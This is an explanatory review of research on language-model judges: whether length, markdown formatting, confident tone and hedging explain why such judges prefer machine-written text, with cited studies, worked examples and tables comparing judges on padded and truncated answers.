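# Length, formatting, confidence and hedging in language-model judges' preference for machine text

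## What is a language-model judge, and when would a surface feature explain its choices?

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade text. It reads one text and returns a score, or reads two and picks one as better. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, sort training data and train new models, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. These uses all assume that the verdict depends on the text's content.

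The assumption may not hold when a person wrote one of the texts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and one open-source judge rate 100 human and 100 machine-written short stories without knowing the source. The judge scored the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions of creativity, while people did so on only two. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that judges chose machine text more often than people did for product descriptions, paper abstracts and, less consistently, film summaries.

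One explanation for language-model judges' preference for machine text is that they reward surface features, which are properties of wording or layout that can change without changing the content. The candidates are length, markdown formatting (bold type, headings and bullet points), a confident tone, and hedging (softening claims).

### How a judge reaches a verdict

A language-model judge produces its evaluation by ordinary text generation. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material being evaluated, C is the prompt around it, ⊕ joins the two, and E is the evaluation that the model P generates. Because x includes formatting marks such as asterisks and heading symbols, the judge receives the layout along with the content.

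A language-model judge commonly either picks one of two answers to a question (pairwise comparison) or gives one answer a numerical score (single-answer scoring). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out drawbacks of both methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of language-model judges. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while single scores can miss small differences between answers and may drift when the judge model changes. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the judge a reference solution to check against.

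Their pairwise prompt is typical. They instruct the judge to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to write a short comparison, and to finish with a letter that picks one answer or declares a tie. They also instruct it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. A judge may struggle to follow all of these instructions at once, since depth and detail usually take more words. The single-answer version lists the same merits but asks for a rating from 1 to 10 and omits the warning about length.

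If the prompt doesn't allow a tie, the judge has to pick a winner even between two texts with the same content, so something other than content must decide. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices cannot show how often this happens. For example, a record of 60% of choices for text A could come from a judge that has a real preference in every case, or from one that regards the texts as equal nine times in ten and splits the rest six to four.

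Judges built this way can agree well with people. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes where neither side declared a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But all the answers in that test came from language models, so the result may not hold when a judge compares a chatbot's answer with one written by a person.

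### Position bias

The best-known distortion is position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular place, often the first, regardless of its text. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

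Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem, and its direction varies. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated that Llama-3.1-8B favoured the first answer, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B favoured it more strongly, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite strongly favoured the second.

The standard remedy is to run each pair twice with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times and called everything else a tie; *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) follows the same rule. Zhang and colleagues show why the swap works. Let θ stand for how strongly the judge favours answer A because of anything in the text, and β for the pull of the first position. The log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are then

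- 2θ + 2β when A comes first,
- 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

Adding the two lines cancels β, and subtracting them cancels θ. If the log-odds are 3 with A first and −1 with A second, then θ is 0.5 and β is 1. The judge favours A and would choose it about 73% of the time if order had no effect, but position has twice the effect of the text. Separating the two effects requires results from both orders.

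Order effects can also hide a preference for machine text. Laurito and colleagues describe a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of which text it is, and in the other 20% picks the machine text nine times in ten. Overall, it chooses the machine text 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference. But swapping the order controls only for position. Length, layout and tone stay with the text in either position, so θ includes their effects.

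### Benchmarks, training and preference models

Judges are mainly used to grade answers during training and to score finished models, and a single project often uses them for both. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini graded answers while three models were being trained, and GPT-4.1 then scored the finished models on three benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Using judges at both stages can compound a bias. If both judges reward bullet points, the model learns to use more of them, and its higher benchmark score is then mistaken for progress.

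Training also relies on a different kind of grader, the preference model, which much of the literature calls a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Engineers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. They then treat the difference between two such numbers as a prediction of the annotator's choice:

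P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training adjusts the model to make this probability high across all the comparisons, by minimising its negative logarithm. The probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 to an 88% chance. Developers use the finished model to pick the best of several candidate answers, or use its score as the reward that another model is trained to maximise.

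A prompted judge works from written instructions, but a preference model of this kind receives only the question and the answer, so nobody can instruct it to disregard length. Any pattern in the annotators' choices can end up in its score, including a habit of picking the longer answer. However, it scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot bias it. Some judges fall between the two types. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for grading legal answers, covers prompted general models, models with a numerical output, and models that developers have fine-tuned to write out their judgments. Many developers also now use prompted judges to produce the comparisons from which preference models learn, so a prompted judge's bias can pass to a preference model.

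### Two conditions for an explanation

A surface feature can explain why a judge picks machine text only if the feature is more common in machine text than in human text, and the judge rewards it more than any accompanying improvement in content warrants.

The model that Xu and colleagues use makes the logic visible. The log-odds that a judge prefers text a, shown first, to text b are

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

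Here θ is the quality of each text's content alone (a narrower meaning than in the position example), x is the amount of some feature in the text, c is the reward the judge attaches to that feature, and κ is position bias. The feature contributes c(x_a − x_b), which is zero if machine and human texts contain equal amounts of the feature or if the judge is indifferent to it. If c is negative and machine text has more of the feature, the feature works against machine text, and the judge prefers machine text in spite of it.

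Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of machine texts and 10% of human texts have bullet points, and that having them adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the judge chooses a text. On average, this raises the machine text's log-odds by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35. If the judge would otherwise choose each text half the time, it would now choose the machine text about 59% of the time.

To explain the gap between judges and people, the judge must also reward a surface feature more than people do. If readers like bullet points as much as the judge does, bullets raise the rates at which both choose machine text equally, and the gap stays the same.

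In real texts the features rarely change one at a time. Take two invented answers to the question of how to keep basil alive on a windowsill. A person writes:

> Put it in your sunniest window and water it when the soil feels dry. Mine kept dying until I stopped leaving the pot in a saucer of water.

A chatbot writes:

> Basil thrives indoors with the right care! Here are the essentials:
>
> - **Light:** Provide at least six hours of direct sun a day.
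> - **Water:** Water when the top of the soil is dry, and never leave the pot standing in water.
> - **Pruning:** Pinch off the tips every week or two to keep the plant bushy.
>
> Keep in mind that results may vary with your home's conditions.

The chatbot's answer is more than twice as long as the person's. It has bullets and bold type, a surer tone ("thrives", "never") and a polite disclaimer at the end. Its content is also better in some ways, since it gives a figure for sunlight and mentions pruning. The person names a likely cause of death from experience. A judge that picks the chatbot's answer could be responding to any of these differences, and one verdict isn't enough to tell which. Removing the bullets and bold type while keeping every word would make a controlled pair for testing the effect of layout, but not of length or tone.

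A judge may prefer machine text for reasons other than its surface features. The text may have better content, as the pruning advice suggests. The judge also finds typical machine phrasing easy to predict (low perplexity) and may score predictable text higher. Or the judge may recognise and favour its own output, a self-preference that need not extend to text from other models.

### Kinds of hedging, and what counts as a flaw

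"Hedging" covers several habits that a judge might treat differently. "I think basil needs six hours of sun" is explicit uncertainty, because the writer makes a definite claim and signals doubt about it. "Basil needs a fair amount of sun" is vagueness, which expresses no doubt but commits the writer to very little. "Results may vary with your home's conditions" is a polite disclaimer that leaves the claims before it as firm as they were.

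Phrases that lower the stated certainty, such as "I think" or "possibly", are called weakeners, and phrases that raise it, such as "definitely", are called strengtheners. Readers notice these phrases. In examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated the certainty of sentences from 0 to 100. A sentence with "if I recall correctly" and "might" averaged 55, a plain statement averaged 78, and a sentence that began "I'm positive" averaged 90. The sentences concerned different facts, so the gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of the phrasing. A weakener does not always signal doubt. In "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", an example from *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), the speaker may be quite sure and use "might" only to be polite.

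Because of these distinctions, two studies of hedging can count different things. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a word list with terms such as "perhaps", "probably" and "may". Applied to the basil examples, the list would miss "a fair amount of sun" and count "results may vary" as uncertainty. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives no credit for filler that puts no real limit on a claim, so it would probably exclude the disclaimer. It also puts "I think" in the same category as "often" and "in some cases".

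A judge's preference for length or formatting is a bias only when the extra words or layout add nothing the reader can use. Someone assembling a bookcase wants numbered steps, and a student may want a long explanation, so a judge is right to prefer answers that provide them. Confidence and hedging should match the evidence. A firm tone misleads when the writer has weak grounds for the claim, even if the reader likes it, and "I think" improves an answer when the doubt is real.

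## Is machine text longer, more formatted and more hedged than human text?

Machine text is usually longer than human text, but not in every genre. Markdown distinguishes the two only where writers use it at all. Studies disagree on whether machine text is more hedged, partly because they count different words in different kinds of writing.

### Length

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, compared people's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. The English part of their corpus, HC3, contains 24,322 questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The human answers averaged 142.5 words and ChatGPT's averaged 198.1, which is 39% more.

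The length gap varied widely by genre. On short factual questions, people averaged 35.1 words and ChatGPT 131.7, nearly four times as many. ChatGPT's medical answers were more than twice as long as people's (209.6 words against 93.0), but its financial answers were only 12% longer. People wrote more than ChatGPT on computer-science encyclopedia entries (229.3 words against 208.3). The Chinese part of HC3 has a similar reversal for encyclopedia entries and a larger one for psychology questions, where people's answers were about one and a half times as long as ChatGPT's.

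ChatGPT's average length varied much less across genres than people's did. Its English averages ranged from 132 to 226 words, while people's ranged from 35 to 229, so the size of the gap depended mostly on how much people wrote. The encyclopedia result needs some care because Guo and colleagues took the human texts from Wikipedia and built questions around them, so those texts weren't written as answers.

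Readers did not always prefer the longer answers. Guo and colleagues asked volunteers who often used ChatGPT whether they would find its answer or a human's more helpful. The volunteers chose ChatGPT's answer for 72% of the short factual questions but only 23% of the medical ones, although its answers were much longer in both genres. Guo and colleagues think volunteers may have preferred the human medical answers partly because they were direct. The percentages are rough because the study sampled only about 30 questions per genre.

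Newer models also write at length. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and compared their reviews with the official ones. The strengths and weaknesses sections averaged 155 words in the human reviews. The models' averages ran from 194 words for Llama-3.3-70B to 516 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and most were two to three times the human figure. The prompt may account for some of this, because it required the models to assess every paper on six dimensions, including novelty, clarity and reproducibility. But some of the human reviews date from after ChatGPT's release, and if reviewers used chatbots to write them, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

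Language models can write more than people even when asked to be brief. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either a language model or another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. The models were instructed to be very concise, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote 69.9 words per chat and DeepSeek v3 wrote 51.1, against 14.2 for people. This is an extreme case, because the people had to type their messages within a limit of three minutes per question.

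A numerical target works better. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, asked four models for 1,500-word argumentative essays. The essays averaged 105 sentences, slightly more than the 93 to 97 in the human essays from the same study.

Small changes to a question can also change the length of the answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 50 medical questions to five models, with and without an opening such as "As a physician, I need to know". Stating any identity made the answers about 45% longer, even though the models were told to be concise. A length gap measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another. In LLM-REVal, a simulation of peer review, the machine-written papers were shorter than the human ones, so a verbosity bias would count against the machine text.

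### Formatting

Chatbots differ so much in their use of markdown that a classifier can often identify which one wrote an answer from the formatting alone. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 texts from each of several models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. In one test, they kept only the markdown (bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks) and replaced every word with "xxx". The classifier still picked the right chatbot out of five commercial ones 73.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With four smaller open models trained to follow instructions, it was right 77.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

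These scores reflect different formatting habits. Many of Claude's answers contained no bold type or headings, while ChatGPT tended to put a heading at the top and bold the key point of each numbered item. A judge biased towards formatting would therefore favour the chatbots that format most heavily, rather than all machine text equally. These models date from 2024, and current ones may format differently.

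Sun and colleagues did not include human text, so their results can't show how much more markdown chatbots use than people. Their tests of base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, offer indirect evidence. From markdown alone, the classifier identified which of four base models had written a text 38.5% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Sun and colleagues think this is because base models mostly write plain text. Base models imitate text that is largely human, which would suggest that people format less than chatbots do. This evidence is weak, however, because the base models continued passages from web pages while the chatbots answered users' requests, and web pages often lose their bold type and headings when developers convert them into training text.

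Readers seem to associate lists with machines. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked researchers in language processing to compare passages from papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. In follow-up interviews with five of them, bullet lists came up as one sign of machine writing, along with punctuation and a lack of variety in words and sentence lengths. This is evidence about what readers believe, and the researchers' guesses were not very accurate.

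In many comparisons, neither text contains markdown. Laurito and colleagues used product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries, which are normally plain prose, as are the short stories in the study by Tutone and colleagues. A format bias cannot affect the choice between two such texts. Formatting is a more plausible explanation for a judge's preference when the judge compares a chatbot's answer with a person's forum reply, as in the basil example.

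Developers can also remove the markdown by asking for plain text. Sun and colleagues asked four instruction-trained models for plain text, and all four produced it. A classifier that read the full text still identified the model 91.4% of the time, down from 96.3%. Most of what makes a model's writing recognisable is therefore in its words, and a judge could respond to those even in unformatted text.

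### Hedging and confidence

In the persuasion chats, people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often per word than Claude and DeepSeek did, even though the people could earn money by being convincing. Liu and colleagues searched the chats for nearly a hundred expressions from a list by the linguist Ken Hyland, including "maybe", "probably", "likely", "might" and "in my opinion".

The prompt told the models to persuade and never to add disclaimers, so the chats can't show how often a chatbot would add a line like "results may vary" to an ordinary answer. The word list also measures hedging imprecisely. It includes "about", "would" and "should", which often don't express doubt, and leaves out "I think", which usually does.

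Claude's average chat was almost five times as long as a person's, so even if people hedged 40% more often per word, the typical Claude chat still contained about three and a half times as many hedges. Whether a judge would treat the machine text as more hedged therefore depends on whether it responds to the total number of hedges or to their rate per word.

Liu and colleagues also counted words that express strong conviction. Both models used more "maximizers", such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally", than people did. Claude used fewer "boosters" (milder words such as "very" and "really") than people did, while DeepSeek used them heavily. The booster count is less reliable because it includes "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses. Neither list contains "definitely", which both models use repeatedly in the paper's sample chats, so the counts may understate how sure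 the models sounded.

Human readers may also respond to this tone. In the chats with Claude and with people, quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used more maximizers, while hedge density made no detectable difference. But maximizers may not have been the cause, since they may have occurred alongside other features that Liu and colleagues did not measure.

Peer reviews offer a different measure of confidence because reviewers state it as a number. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested reported confidence about 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the human reviewers did. However, a review with a high confidence score may not sound confident, and a judge that reads only the text would not see the score.

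#### Real doubt and performed doubt

A comparison by Bakhshi suggests the opposite, at least for one kind of hedging. It covers 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All the human essays predate ChatGPT's release. Bakhshi distinguishes "genuine" markers, which tie a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of certainty, from "performed" hesitancy, which sounds uncertain but has no such basis. "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory" contains genuine markers. Ending an essay by calling something "an open question" is performed hesitancy if the evidence has settled the question.

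The machine essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice as many as the experts' essays (0.057) and the non-experts' (0.058). 24% of the machine essays ended without a resolution, compared with 8% of the non-experts' essays and under 3% of the experts'. The machine essays had 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than the experts' essays (0.283) but more than the non-experts' (0.182).

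Counting the two kinds of marker together gives a different result, with 0.356 markers per sentence for the models, 0.340 for the experts and 0.240 for the non-experts. By this count, models would appear to hedge about as much as experts and about 50% more than non-experts. The totals are only a rough guide to hedging, since Bakhshi's genuine markers include "must", which can make a claim sound more certain.

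Two features of the study make its count of performed hesitancy less reliable. First, the prompt told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers never received. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could also have encouraged empty gestures of doubt. Second, a language model labelled the markers, without a full check against human coders. That check matters more here than it would for a simple word count, because separating real doubt from performed doubt takes judgement.

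#### Wrong answers without a hedge

Sadi and colleagues tested whether models hedge when a question lacks a key detail. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered about two-thirds of the incomplete questions, and asked for clarification or declined to answer in the remaining cases.

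Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%), but hedging was a poor guide to which answers to trust. They hedged about as often in wrong guesses at incomplete questions as in wrong answers to complete ones. Zhou and colleagues (2024) also found that models seldom express uncertainty.

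Sadi and colleagues sorted answers into "hedged", "qualified" and "assertive", and counted only the first group as hedged. The 75.3% figure combines the other two groups. Qualified answers made up 73.2% of wrong answers, but that category covers plain statements as well as answers with "likely" or "generally". Only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, with words like "definitely". The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have hedged their own mistakes more often. The instruction to answer concisely may also have discouraged hedging.

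#### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies define hedging. "Basil likely needs six hours of sun" is hedged according to Liu and colleagues' list, but Sadi and colleagues would class it as qualified and therefore unhedged. Sadi and colleagues count "I think basil needs six hours of sun" as hedged, but the list misses it.

People find verbal uncertainty hard to code, even with a written definition. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

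Other studies use different categories. *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), a comparison of student and ChatGPT essays, counts "definitely" and "potentially" together as modal expressions, so a higher count could mean that a text sounds more certain or less certain. Miletić and Falk found more adverbial clauses and negations in machine-polished passages and interpret them as a sign of more qualified sentences, but an adverbial clause such as "because the soil was dry" expresses no doubt.

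The studies also use different measures. Liu and colleagues count hedges per word, Bakhshi counts markers per sentence, and Sadi and colleagues record whether an answer is hedged at all. A 300-word answer with a single "might" would count as hedged on the last measure but score very low on the first.

The answer also depends on genre and field. A person chatting about a trivia question writes differently from an expert writing for a magazine, and each study compared models with only some kinds of human writer, or with none. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, hedging fell in the abstracts of arXiv preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology, but rose in abstracts from medRxiv, a site for medical preprints. The use of words expressing certainty also accelerated on medRxiv, so hedging and certainty are not simply opposites.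 These abstracts mix human and machine writing, and the study relies on word lists, so it can't show which hedges the models added or removed.

First-person hedges are more likely to mark human text. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) lists first-person pronouns among the features that distinguish student reports written before language models became widespread. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that people argue from personal experience more often, while machine-written essays rely more on statistics and logic. A writer who rarely uses "I" will rarely write "I think", so a study that counts "I think" and "in my opinion" is more likely than one that counts "may" and "generally" to find that people hedge more than models do.

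The results would be compatible if models express less doubt about particular claims than people do, but make more general remarks about how uncertain or complicated a subject is. That would explain the unhedged wrong answers, the lower rate of hedging in the chats and the performed hesitancy in the essays. The non-experts' essays fit less well, because they contained fewer genuine markers than the machine essays did. If this account is right, a judge would tend to favour human text if it rewards "I think" and machine text if it rewards polite remarks about complexity.

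| Feature | Genre | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Short factual answers | Machine text much longer |
| Length | Computer-science encyclopedia entries | Human text slightly longer |
| Length | Peer reviews | Machine text longer, usually two to three times |
| Markdown | Chatbot answers | Varies by model; no direct human count |
| Markdown | Abstracts, product descriptions, short stories | Usually none in either |
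| Hedging terms per word | Persuasion chats | More in human text |
| Maximizers per word | Persuasion chats | More in machine text |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | Argumentative essays | About twice as much in machine text |
| Genuine markers per sentence | Argumentative essays | Machine text between experts and non-experts |

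## Do judges prefer longer answers when the content is the same?

Some judges prefer longer answers even when the content is the same, others show no preference, and the newest ones tend to give obvious padding lower scores. Testing this is hard because longer answers usually contain more information, so researchers have to add words without adding content.

### The repetitive-list test

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues defined verbosity bias as favouring a longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate than a shorter one. To test for it, they took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals. A list of five points became a list of ten that made each point twice. A judge failed if it preferred this version to the original answer.

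GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All the judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures came from the repeated items rather than a general inability to declare ties.

Few readers want every point made twice, so the result is easy to interpret even without a human baseline. But the test covers only lists and one crude kind of padding, so GPT-4's low failure rate is weak evidence about how it judges ordinary long answers.

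### When the longer answer may be better

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) looked at ordinary answers instead. They had Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, seeing each pair in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. When the difference was small, the pattern depended on the prompt.

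Saito and colleagues concede that this doesn't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. A blog post with more sights and more detail is arguably better, and nobody had an independent measure of the quality of these answers.

They therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared two conversations with a chatbot and marked the more helpful one. People also tended to choose the longer text here, so the useful comparison is between the judge's errors in two situations:

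verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer)

A judge that favors length no more than people do should disagree with them about equally often whether they chose the shorter or the longer text, and so score near zero. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so both disagreed with people much more often when people had chosen the shorter text. GPT-4 did well on the lists, but on this measure it favored length considerably more than people did.

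However, annotators' mistakes can also produce a positive score. Suppose the longer text is better in 70% of pairs and annotators label 80% of pairs correctly. They would be wrong in 37% of the pairs where they chose the shorter text, but only 10% of those where they chose the longer. An unbiased judge that is always right would disagree with exactly these mistaken labels and score 0.27. Some of the 0.328 may come from such mistakes, but the real error rate is hard to estimate because HH-RLHF has only one human label per pair.

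The preference for longer answers may also depend on the task. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 rated shorter summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it scored each summary separately.

### Separating padding from information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate what length adds from what it merely accompanies. They start from the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's answers win against a set of reference answers. In their account, the quality that a judge sees in an answer z to a question x has two parts:

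Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is "desirability", which doesn't depend on length and covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. H is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the answer is given the question.

One study tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. GPT-4 answered each instruction under several prompts, then judged those answers against its ordinary ones, so a win rate of 50% means no overall preference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Asking for long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lowered it. But asking for comprehensive coverage raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for brief answers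 cut it to 16.0%.

These results rule out a judge that simply counts words, but they don't show that GPT-4 rewards only useful information, because conditional entropy doesn't distinguish useful facts from irrelevant ones. In the basil example, a digression about the writer's kitchen might be as unpredictable as the advice about sunlight. Entropy also rose with word count in Hu and colleagues' data, so it is hard to separate the effects of length and information with this measure alone.

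Their human study is more informative. They asked 25 people who work with language models to make the same comparisons, and GPT-4's preference for detail was no stronger than these readers' preference. The readers chose the brief answers 10.8% of the time and the comprehensive ones 61.6%, a rise of 51 points, compared with 50 for GPT-4. When Llama 3 70B wrote the answers, the rise was 40 points for both. When Qwen1.5 72B wrote them, it was 36 points for people and about 30 for GPT-4.

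GPT-4 and people could still disagree on individual cases. When one instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of roughly 600 words, while people preferred a much shorter one, presumably because the question hardly needs a long answer.

#### Matching the lengths

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to control for answer length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference in the same band.

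Comparing the new references with AlpacaEval's original ones, which average 364 words, shows how far GPT-4's preference for length goes:

| Average length of the new answers | Win rate against the original answers |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

The win rate rose steeply up to about 700 words and then fell slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

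When lengths were matched, the comprehensive answers' win rate fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, losing about two-thirds of its lead over 50%, and the brief answers' win rate rose from 16.0% to 28.4%. People's choices shifted in the same way, and GPT-4's results came within about a point of theirs, compared with gaps of four to five points before. But not all of the drop can be attributed to bias, because a longer reference answer also contains more information, and matching the lengths removes the benefit of that information along with any undeserved reward for length.

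AdapAlpaca can show how much of a model's apparent progress depends on length. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made the largest Tülu 2 model's answers 45% longer and raised its win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. Most of the gain therefore remained on AdapAlpaca, as it did for the two smaller versions. However, GPT-4 was the judge for all of these figures and also wrote the reference answers.

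### Filler pairs and truncated pairs

A more direct approach is to write pairs in which the extra text is filler. Soumik (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges*, as part of a comparison of nine ways to reduce bias in five judges. The study used two existing benchmarks and a new set of 375 pairs, with separate groups for length, position, markdown and the model that wrote the answer.

Two groups concern length:

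- **Expansion pairs.** Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, general facts and following instructions. It then expanded each answer with elaboration but no new facts. The originals average 64 words and the expansions 178. An unbiased judge should declare a tie.
- **Truncation pairs.** Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length at a sentence boundary. Here the longer text really is more complete, and a judge should prefer it.

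For the expansion pairs, Soumik subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter text from the share for the longer one. The score runs from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer), and ties move it towards zero. A judge that never declared a tie and chose the longer text 72% of the time would score 0.72 − 0.28 = +0.44.

Comparing the two groups helps distinguish judges that respond to length from judges that respond to content. A judge that rewards length regardless of content would score high on both. A judge that responds only to content would score around zero or below on the expansions but still choose the complete answers in the truncation pairs. A judge that ignores both length and content would get about half of the truncation pairs right.

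| Judge | Expansion score, simple prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step prompt | Truncation accuracy, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 1.00 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer text even when it added no facts. GPT-4o and Claude did not, but they almost always chose the longer text when it was more complete, so they can't have been choosing by length. For Llama and the Gemini models, high truncation accuracy is weaker evidence that they recognise completeness, since a judge that always picked the longer text would score a perfect 1.00.

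Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance, since a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that it chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer one. Its score also turned positive when Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and GPT-4o's rose to +0.26. When Soumik combined this analysis with a scoring rubric and ran each pair in both orders, Claude scored +0.14 and GPT-4o +0.28. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to treat the longer answer as more thorough. A judge that appears neutral on length with one prompt may therefore favour longer answers with another.

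In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted each verdict by which text was actually longer, after an earlier analysis that went by position had given inflated values. This fixes the scoring, but the longer text in those pairs is the original rather than a padded version of it, so the score mixes two kinds of comparison. Soumik also has no human baseline for length. Some readers may prefer a 178-word explanation to a 64-word one, even if the facts are the same.

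### Newer judges and padding

Soumik ran these experiments in 2025, and the judges have changed since. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). They mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, but they also ran ordinary language-model judges on the same prompts for comparison.

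The length test uses 500 mathematics and science questions from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. Each question comes with two correct answers of similar length, one clear and coherent, the other less so. For example, the clear answer works out the price of a pen in three plain sentences, while the other reaches the same price in rambling slang. GPT-4-Turbo padded the answers with relevant but redundant phrases.

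CALM pads only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues point out that this can reveal a judge that rewards padding but not one that punishes it, because a judge that punishes padding will still choose the better answer. They therefore ran a separate test in which they padded the better answer. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
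|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
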